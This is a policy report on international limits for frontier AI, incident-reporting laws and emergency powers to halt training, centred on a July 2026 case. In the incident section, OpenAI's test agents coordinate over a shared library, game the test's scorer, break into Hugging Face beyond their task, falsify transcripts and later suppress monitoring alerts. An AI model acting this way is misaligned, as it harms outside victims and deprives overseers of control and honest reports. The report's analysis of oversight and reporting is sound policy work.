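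The United States and China would form an executive council that acts only by consensus. A technical body beneath it could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is a sensible way to keep the thresholds up to date. The arrangement for surprise inspections is worse because each one needs the council's consensus, which would let either country block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that one member demands goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. An AI treaty could copy that rule, but its council would first need more than two members.

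For serious violations, the text permits members to sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware once milder measures have failed, and other members promise not to retaliate. That threat might deter a small state, but it is much less believable against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons. The penalties are therefore weakest for the two countries whose compliance matters most.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful AI capabilities and the American lead. They also recognise that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that a race could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence, which would be worse. Their plan would let people keep running existing models because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. That assumption is now out of date. A year later, Amodei was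 citing AI's ability to speed up AI research as his reason to slow down. A treaty signed now would probably have to restrict how companies use their models as well as how they train them, and Scher and colleagues expected controls on use to be more invasive.

### An agency backed by control of chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes building on existing institutions. Governments would first regulate training runs at home, perhaps eventually requiring approval for the largest. An International AI Agency would then turn national rules into common standards and check that members followed them. The agency would grow out of the national institutes that test AI models, and would try inspecting data centres only after years of simpler work. The IAEA developed similarly. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered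 only research reactors and small power reactors.

A second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to comply. Its members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. These chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that lost access could not rely on its stockpile for long. Few governments would have to take part at first because, by Belfield's count, many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods.

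The last institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, where partner countries that contribute more money get more say and earlier deliveries. He thinks a joint project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a purely private or national one, but the hardest of the three to achieve.

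Like the IAEA, Belfield's agency would promote the technology while making it safer. It would not cap training, and it would slow a developer only if regulators refused to approve a run. He also expects it to start without China, because of the general rivalry, the existing chip controls and the fear of spying. Unlike the current controls, the chip agreement would at least let China earn access to chips by accepting checks. But if China declined, American companies would accept limits that their main foreign rival did not, which is what Trump objects to.

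The design also depends on frontier training becoming so expensive that only a few companies and governments can afford it. Belfield expected that runs of 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030, and wrote that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train across many sites. Kaplan's disclosure that several frontier Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP makes the joint project look less necessary. The case for the chip bargain has weakened less, because companies still need huge numbers of chips for experiments and serving customers.

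### Letting national rules converge

Governments could also align their national rules without a treaty. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a Geneva security institute, finds that very different countries share worries about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. It also finds similar remedies. South Korea uses roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point for its most demanding rules, a Chinese standards committee has a special tier near the same number, and a bill drafted in the US House of Representatives would set a comparable threshold. Several countries want tests before release and prompt reports of serious incidents.

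This approach can start immediately and doesn't require countries to trust one another, but it also demands the least. None of these rules caps training, and the shared threshold is already out of date. American developers give the government early access to new models only voluntarily. Countries can loosen their rules whenever they like. In 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk uses by 16 months, although those obligations are separate from its rules for frontier models.

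Aligned rules would help with pacing mainly by producing comparable information about what developers are building. Governments would need that information to enforce a limit, but they would still have to agree on one.

### When cheating pays

A binding limit has to make cheating a bad bet. Say that a government gains 100 from a secret training run that nobody discovers and loses 150 if inspectors catch it, compared with keeping to the agreement. If the chance of detection is p, the expected value of cheating is

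100(1 − p) − 150p = 100 − 250p.

This is negative when p is above 0.4, so inspectors need more than a 40% chance of catching the cheat. Five independent checks, each with only a 10% chance of noticing the run, would together have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵).

The calculation assumes, however, that detection always leads to punishment. If other governments punish only half of the violations they detect, and an unpunished cheat keeps its 100, the chance of detection must exceed 80% to deter cheating. If they punish fewer than 40%, even certain detection is not enough. Punishing a powerful state is expensive, so governments often prefer to call the evidence ambiguous.

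The gain of 100 is also a guess about what leaders believe. If a government thinks that whoever wins AI wins everything, it might value success at 1,000, and the required chance of detection rises to 87%. A government that thinks the secret model could kill its own citizens might see no gain, and inspectors would hardly be needed to deter it. Whether a government is deterred therefore depends at least as much on what its leaders think of the danger as on how good the inspections are.

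Fear that a rival is cheating can also lead a government to cheat. An otherwise honest government that expects to lose 60 because its rival is probably cheating will cheat unless the chance of detection is above 64%. Inspections discourage this both by reassuring each side about the other and by making cheating more likely to be exposed.

If inspectors discover a prohibited training run only after it ends, the violating state already has the model and can copy it within hours. Sanctions might still hurt that state, but they would not take the model away. Negotiators should therefore care most about the chance of detecting a run while it is still under way.

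### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep theirs but promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

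The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, more than almost any other arms agreement. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Along with the treaty, American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan probably helped keep the number low. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and many members complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm.

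North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a country can use a treaty and then leave it. North Korea joined in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. They soon found that its plutonium samples did not match its declaration, and asked to see two sites it had not declared. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. The next year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal broke down in 2002, and in January 2003 North Korea left, claiming that only one day of its three months' notice remained. It tested a bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within days, but they did not stop the programme.

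Inspectors caught North Korea cheating more than a decade before its first nuclear test, but other governments found no penalty or reward that stopped it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also let a country that withdrew keep the facilities it had built while it was a member.

Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by making a departing country hand over or disable its large chip clusters during its 12 months' notice. But a government that leaves in order to train a banned model has little reason to give up the chips it needs. They also suggest stronger measures, such as switches that let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. These would work better if governments accepted them, but China has already questioned Nvidia over an alleged remote off switch, and the Pentagon would presumably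 be just as wary of a Chinese one.

The NPT is a better model for Belfield's proposal than for a US-China limit. It worked partly because both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and it set no ceiling on their own arsenals. They negotiated separate treaties to limit those. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles and allowed inspections for 13 years, but the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. The first strategic arms reduction treaty, START I, took nine years of on-and-off talks.

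### The Basel Committee

Bank regulators have coordinated for half a century without a treaty. In 1974 the failure of Herstatt, a German bank, left foreign banks unpaid in the middle of currency trades. The central banks of the main industrial countries then set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, including China. It decides by consensus, and its standards have no legal force until members put them into national law, which they sometimes fail to do.

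The first Basel accord, in 1988, set a minimum capital requirement for internationally active banks of 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Capital absorbs losses, but it is expensive, so a country that requires more of it than others do puts its own banks at a disadvantage. Negotiations were deadlocked until January 1987, when American and British regulators agreed on a common standard and suggested they might apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan and the other countries in the talks soon joined a wider agreement, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted the accord in some form.

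Members have followed later standards much less evenly. In 2014 the Committee's own reviewers judged the European Union "materially non-compliant", mainly because it had softened some rules, and no penalty followed. Members agreed on further reforms in 2017 and later moved the starting date to January 2023. The European Union began applying most of them only in 2025, and the United States also missed the date. American regulators applied the Committee's full liquidity rule only to the largest banks, so the rule did not cover Silicon Valley Bank.

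The Basel banking rules show that informal standards can spread quickly when the countries with the biggest markets insist on them. The European Union and the United States could try the same with AI by refusing to admit models whose developers do not meet a common testing standard. But banks need access to New York and London, whereas a company or an army can use a powerful model without selling it abroad. Adoption as slow and uneven as Basel's would also do more damage in AI. When a country applies a bank rule two years late, other countries' banks lose some business, but the same delay in applying an AI limit could let its developers build several generations of models.

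### What Chinese sources propose

China supports international AI governance but has not proposed a limit on compute. Its main project is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to found in Shanghai in July 2026. The organization's declared aims include beneficial, safe and fair AI development. The chair of a high-level meeting in Shanghai that month also issued a statement calling for early warning of risks, emergency response and international mechanisms for managing a crisis.

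The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and deliberately sets no compute threshold, which weakens GCSP's case that countries are converging on 10²⁶ FLOP. Researchers at Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and other Chinese bodies wrote the paper, with a co-lead from Cambridge and contributors from companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu. It does not represent the Chinese government's position.

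Its five priorities for cooperation are comparable safety tests, verification of safety commitments, incident reporting and joint response, rules for agents and open models, and help for countries with fewer resources. None is a cap on compute, but on superintelligence the Chinese authors are closer to Scher and colleagues than that omission suggests. They write that nobody has rigorous scientific guarantees that superintelligence would stay controllable, and that development that could lead to it should proceed cautiously until safety is established. For dangers that are hard to reverse, they want developers to set capability thresholds in advance and keep the option of shutting a system down. Chinese negotiators may therefore find a limit based on test results easier to accept than one based on FLOP. The work leaves out military AI, which a treaty would have to cover.

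Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai are much more sceptical. Their *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) examines the conditional pause that Anthropic proposed in June, days after it filed confidentially to go public. The researchers suspect that the warning was also meant to advertise the company's technology. They also point out that Anthropic helps American intelligence agencies, which makes it an odd advocate for global restraint. More broadly, they conclude that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily.

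They direct much of this at a pause led by companies, arguing that such initiatives are unlikely to work unless states enforce them. Their argument does not rule out an agreement between governments, although they do not propose one.

### The G7 and the United Nations

Neither of the main diplomatic meetings in summer 2026 produced a limit on compute, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The G7 leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June and had lunch with the heads of several AI companies. They adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. Their other talks on AI dealt with supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure.

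The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and invited all 193 member states. Secretary-General António Guterres came closest to discussing compute when he urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The UN's new scientific panel presented its first findings but declined to recommend policies because it feared this would politicise its evidence. In the consultations beforehand, most other groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, so many of them evidently worry more about having too little AI than about other countries' excess.

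The United States is building its own group, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories after its June summit. Its members include several countries that a chip bargain like Belfield's would need, but its purpose is to speed up AI.

### Is an agreement verifiable, and does anyone want one?

Researchers at Fudan University argue that companies can train models secretly in private data centres, and that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups also develop AI. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute and most start-ups could not train a frontier model today. Belfield gives a similar reply to critics who say that AI is only software. He accepts that the finished model is software, but points out that training it takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity.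 This reply will become weaker every year as algorithms improve.

Military computing is harder to limit. In May 2026 the US Defense Department agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on its classified networks. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, with fewer visits by foreign inspectors. That would make a treaty easier to sign, but a state that wanted to cheat would know to hide its violations at those sites.

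The Fudan researchers also say that AI would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated. If talks took nine years, as they did for START I, and training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, any limit proposed at the start would be off by a factor of about 10 million by the end. Negotiators could instead agree on who sets the limit and how often. Scher and colleagues' fast track does this, but both governments would have to let an international official tighten limits on their companies, even if only for 30 days.

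The strongest objection is that neither government wants a limit. Both rebuffed Amodei's call in September. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger. Others think it will take a disaster. GCSP replies more modestly that states usually build a comprehensive regime out of narrow, practical steps. It cites American plans for a protocol with China to keep advanced models from terrorists. But two rivals can easily agree to keep a weapon from third parties, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the NPT, without limiting themselves.

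China has more to gain from a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would hold American and Chinese developers to the same size of training run and so cancel most of the advantage the United States gets from having more chips. The United States has more to gain from Belfield's chip bargain, which would preserve that advantage. A deal acceptable to both would therefore probably have to combine a limit on training with some relaxation of chip controls.

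A formal treaty before 2030 looks unlikely even if minds change soon. The talks on intermediate-range missiles took six years, and the US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority. A president could make a smaller agreement without the Senate. In their plan for reaching the full ban in stages, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China tell each other in advance about training runs above an agreed size. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. The notices made a launch less likely to cause a panic, though they did not limit the missiles.

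No international body has a mandate to negotiate a limit on AI. Governments could create such a mandate at the UN dialogue's second session in New York in May 2027, the last session currently authorised. The United States takes over the G7 presidency that year and will largely decide whether compute limits reach the group's agenda.

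## Detecting and reporting a serious incident

Governments have not agreed to limit AI, but several already require developers to report the worst accidents. Those laws had their first real test in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. California's reporting law was in force, but the state's emergency office concluded that it did not apply to the incident.

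### From an alert to a report

An event inside an AI company goes through roughly five steps before the public hears of it. The company controls nearly all of them.

| Step | Who decides | What encourages delay |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer's monitoring staff, or the victim's | Tests often produce strange behaviour, and most alerts are harmless |
| Judging severity | On-call engineers, then managers | Stopping a test costs research time, and nobody knows the full damage yet |
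| Notifying authorities | Lawyers and executives | A report may invite an investigation, and vague definitions make it easy to argue that none is due |
| Warning other companies | Security staff and lawyers | A warning may admit liability or reveal an unreleased model |
| Publishing | Executives | Embarrassment, trade secrets and the risk of getting facts wrong |

The second step matters most, because if an on-call engineer decides an alert is routine, no lawyer will check whether the law requires a report. Some delay is reasonable. For example, a company that finds a flaw in widely used software should tell the software's maker before the public, or attackers will use the flaw before anyone can fix it.

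### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to sandboxes, isolated computing environments without direct internet access. The agents ran on several models, two of which took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with its safeguards on. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release, and it did most of the damage.

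The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them started leaving messages in an internal software library that all the agents could reach. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had found this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became an organiser and, while active, gave out about a tenth of all assignments. Most of the joint work went into fooling the program that scored the test. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work, and the roughly 700 agents that took part seem to have joined mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

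The agents also tried to hide what they had done. They wrongly expected the scoring program to check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to alter the record. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they also reached five customer datasets. OpenAI's own customers lost no data.

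METR's evidence is limited. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agreed scope excluded the earlier warning signs and OpenAI's handling of them, so the dates on which OpenAI's staff learned of each problem come from OpenAI.

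### Who noticed, and when

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the shared library | Around this time, an OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | An alert shows agents probing the research network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After the library fails, OpenAI finds that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI takes it offline and tells its maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day |
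| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice and says it has told law enforcement | Hugging Face does not know whose agents they were |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask if its own data is safe | |
| 19 July | An alert shows agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI begins stopping the test five and a half hours later |
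| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files | The two companies compare notes and realise they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | |

Nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, OpenAI learned that its own agents had carried it out. OpenAI found this out only after it had contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates that first contact to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's written report does.

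OpenAI already had most of the information it needed. One team had seen agents exchanging messages in May, and the staff who handled the June alert knew about a message board. But OpenAI says that on 5 July its incident response leaders still did not understand how significant the messages were. All three alerts came on weekends, one of them the Independence Day weekend, though OpenAI does not blame weekend staffing.

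OpenAI has since changed what its staff must do when they are unsure. A monitoring system reads the agents' reasoning and should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the people on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas in June staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But monitoring has failed since then. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off.

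Hugging Face told its users much sooner, within days of detecting the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an obstacle that other victims may meet. The company's investigators wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers.

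Early notices contain mistakes. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected how long the attack had lasted and what kind of data it had reached. OpenAI (2026) first said the agents were after the test's answers, a claim that METR's closer reading only partly supports. A week later OpenAI added that agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, whose owners it was still notifying. None of these errors did much harm, and the early notices meant other companies could start checking their own systems in July instead of waiting for the full reports on 26 August. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a thorough investigation can take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

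### What three laws require

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
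3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). PolicyRisk summarises the Act's deadlines, and BillTrack50 lists its penalties. In Europe, the AI Act sets the basic reporting duty. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives the details.

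| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What counts | The four kinds of incident above | The same four | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
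| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from reasonably believing an incident occurred, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
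| Secrecy | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Confidential; anonymised yearly report from 2028 | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.002% of what OpenAI committed to compute for 2026.

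### Was a report due in July?

Whether the attack had to be reported in California depends on the fourth kind of incident, because the attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the conditions for that kind in July and found all of them uncertain. On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

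METR's findings, published 16 days after that hearing, strengthen the case for a report. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR showed that they had falsified parts of their transcripts, though to fool the scoring program rather than the security staff. The condition about tests is also easier to meet than some coverage suggested, because the law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and ExploitGym tests hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

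The remaining condition, about catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena think a hack that did limited damage falls far short of mass casualties. But the law's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and hundreds of agents had just done both. The duty to report also applies only to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If OpenAI's models did, a cautious lawyer would probably have filed a report by 4 August, 15 days after the company connected the two investigations. The law requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI had already published more than that on 21 July, so California would have learned little from the report.

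New York's law, which was not yet in force, would have raised the same doubts about the definition but set a deadline of 23 July.

OpenAI probably had to report the incident to the European AI Office. The incident fits the Act's own list poorly, but the Code covers serious cyberattacks and gives a company five days to report after learning that its model was involved, which would have made the deadline 25 July. OpenAI could argue that the Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. That exemption would probably cover the research model, but it is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale and whose agents also ran code on a Hugging Face server. In any case, the Commission could not yet impose fines in July. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED's account does not name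 them.

### California sues

California used older and broader laws instead. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November in San Francisco. The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. Bonta alleges that they misled the public about safety, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major developer has found, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published.

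Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI told his investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The court will have to decide whether that was misleading. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and without an agreed definition of "lost control", another company might count far fewer or far more incidents from the same events.

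Bonta wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would together owe at least $265,000. A court could instead count each customer who saw a misleading statement as a violation, and each defendant would then owe $2.5 billion for a million customers.

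The suit may deter deception, but it could also make companies less candid. OpenAI has published far more about its failures than most of its rivals, and Bonta is using some of those publications against it. METR admits it worried while drafting its report that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. Legally requiring every developer to report would reduce this problem, because reporting would no longer make a company stand out. OpenAI seems to support such a requirement. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company has asked for a stricter SB 53, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after the July attack.

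### What the laws miss

Internal use is the most obvious gap. A developer may run its unreleased models with fewer safeguards than its public ones, as OpenAI did. The EU exempts much of this internal use, while California does not and also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in it. But a quarterly summary would not have warned anyone in July, and developers still have to report an incident during internal use only if it meets the narrow definition.

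Near misses mostly go unreported too. On 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken control of an internal system. This was the best warning anyone had before the attack, but no American law required the company to tell anyone, because nobody outside it had been harmed. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, even if the events did no damage. To limit the burden, they would let companies send a short notice first and combine minor events in periodic reports. Regulators might receive hundreds of these reports and would need staff who could spot the few that matter.

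The July attack also involved several companies, each of which saw only part of it. Hugging Face knew about the break-in but not who was responsible. OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving but not that they had broken in, and JFrog knew only about a flaw in its software. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, so a single office that received reports from both companies could have connected the reports by 16 July. SB 53 does not require a victim like Hugging Face to report an incident, although any member of the public may do so. Existing industry arrangements for sharing incident data might help, but they depend on the developer recognising that it has something to share.

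Officials also have trouble describing such events. A group of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company had "released" the experimental model. OpenAI never released it, and which European rules apply depends on whether a model has been released.

### The nuclear scale and Fukushima

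Since 1990, nuclear regulators have rated events on a common scale, the International Nuclear Event Scale. It runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Regulators consider the harm to people and the environment, the damage inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed, so even a near miss can get a serious rating. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain is rated 3 because it disabled several safety systems, although it released no radiation.

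An AI scale with similar criteria would rate the July incident low for harm but high for failed protection, since the agents got past the sandbox, the network controls and the monitoring. It would also make the figures of 80 and 27 meaningful by showing how many incidents were at each level. OpenAI is already drafting severity levels for its own use, but regulators will not be able to compare levels across developers if each drafts its own.

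The Fukushima accident showed the limits of such a scale. A tsunami struck the Japanese plant on 11 March 2011. The next day Japan's regulator provisionally rated the accident at one reactor a 4. It raised the rating to 5 for three reactors on 18 March, and on 12 April it rated the whole site a 7, the same as Chernobyl. The French regulator had publicly judged the accident a 6 within days of the tsunami. Most of the radiation had escaped in March, so the jump in April reflected better estimates, but many people thought the accident was getting worse. The estimated release was then about a tenth of Chernobyl's, a difference the scale could not show because it stops at 7.

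An AI rating would have changed at least as often. OpenAI's staff would presumably have chosen a very low level on 27 June, a higher one on 5 July and a much higher one on 20 July. A duty to report should therefore not depend on the rating. A developer could send a short notice as soon as it suspects a serious incident, with a provisional rating that it updates later. Someone else should confirm the rating, because a developer has even more reason to choose a low number than Japan's regulator did, and that regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan also began by rating each reactor separately, and regulators would repeat that mistake if they let each company rate only its own part of an AI incident.

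New York's office can start making rules on 1 January 2027, including rules for follow-up reports, so it could introduce a severity scale without new legislation. Requiring reports of near misses would probably take amendments to both states' laws. Congress could create a single national system, and SB 53 already lets California accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. California's first yearly summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027. If it lists almost none for 2026, legislators will have good evidence that the definition is too narrow.

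## Deciding who may order a halt

A report of a serious incident helps only if somebody who receives it can make the company stop. In July 2026 OpenAI began stopping a test five and a half hours after an alert showed agents attacking its systems. If it had refused, no American official would have had an obvious legal power to stop the test that day. The Chinese government could order a halt almost at once, and British ministers could give themselves the power to do so within hours. The European Commission can take a model off the market, but would normally need weeks.

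Developers have promised to stop themselves, but their promises are not reliable. In Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the twenty failed to publish the safety frameworks they had promised. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems.

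### Emergency powers in the United States

President Trump says existing laws already let the federal government rein in dangerous AI. Experts warn that nobody has tested these laws against frontier models, Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*. In June, an incident involving Anthropic had already caused "a lot of confusion" about the administration's authority to suspend AI technology, according to Shivaram (2026) in *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation*.

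| Power | What it plainly covers | What would be a stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Putting defence orders first, allocating materials and facilities, demanding information | Forbidding a training run |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking dealings with a foreign company | Stopping an American company's model inside the United States |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Closing radio stations in a national emergency, and wire networks in war or under threat of war | Treating a data centre as a communications facility |
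| Court injunction | Stopping a named company from doing something that probably breaks the law | Stopping a lawful training run because it might be dangerous |

The Defense Production Act, which also lets rival companies cooperate without breaking antitrust law, gives the president two relevant powers. Title VII lets him demand information, and President Biden used it to make developers report on their training runs. Title I lets him direct what companies produce and for whom. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, calls moving from demanding information to directing production an "enormous escalation". Even Biden's use of Title VII was controversial, and a Mercatus Center study argues that parts of his order went beyond what the Act allows.

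Government lawyers could defend an order halting a training run under Title I of the 1950 Act by arguing that the president was allocating the chips to another use. They could cite the War Production Board's order of October 1942, which closed non-essential gold mines to free miners and machinery for war work. Congress modelled the Act on such wartime powers, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners nothing. But the board needed the miners elsewhere, while an official stopping a dangerous training run has no other use for the chips. The Act's temporary parts, including Title I, also expire in December 2026 unless Congress renews them, according to Phillips.

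The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is quicker and clearer, but only against foreigners. The president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, and can then block transactions in which a foreign person has an interest. The order takes effect at once, without a hearing. The Act plainly covers a Chinese company's model, but courts have resisted wider uses. In 2020 federal judges stopped Trump from using the Act to ban TikTok, partly because the Act exempts "informational materials". That exemption might also cover what a language model writes. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

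The idea that the president has an "internet kill switch" comes from Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. Even if a court accepted that a data centre is a facility for wire communication, closing the network would only cut off users and any agents that had escaped, while the chips inside could go on training.

Courts act more slowly than presidents, but their orders rest on firmer legal ground. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the company, if the applicant gives specific facts showing immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once. To get a longer injunction, the applicant must show that it would probably win the case and would probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that fairness and the public interest favour granting one. The company can appeal, but has to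 obey in the meantime.

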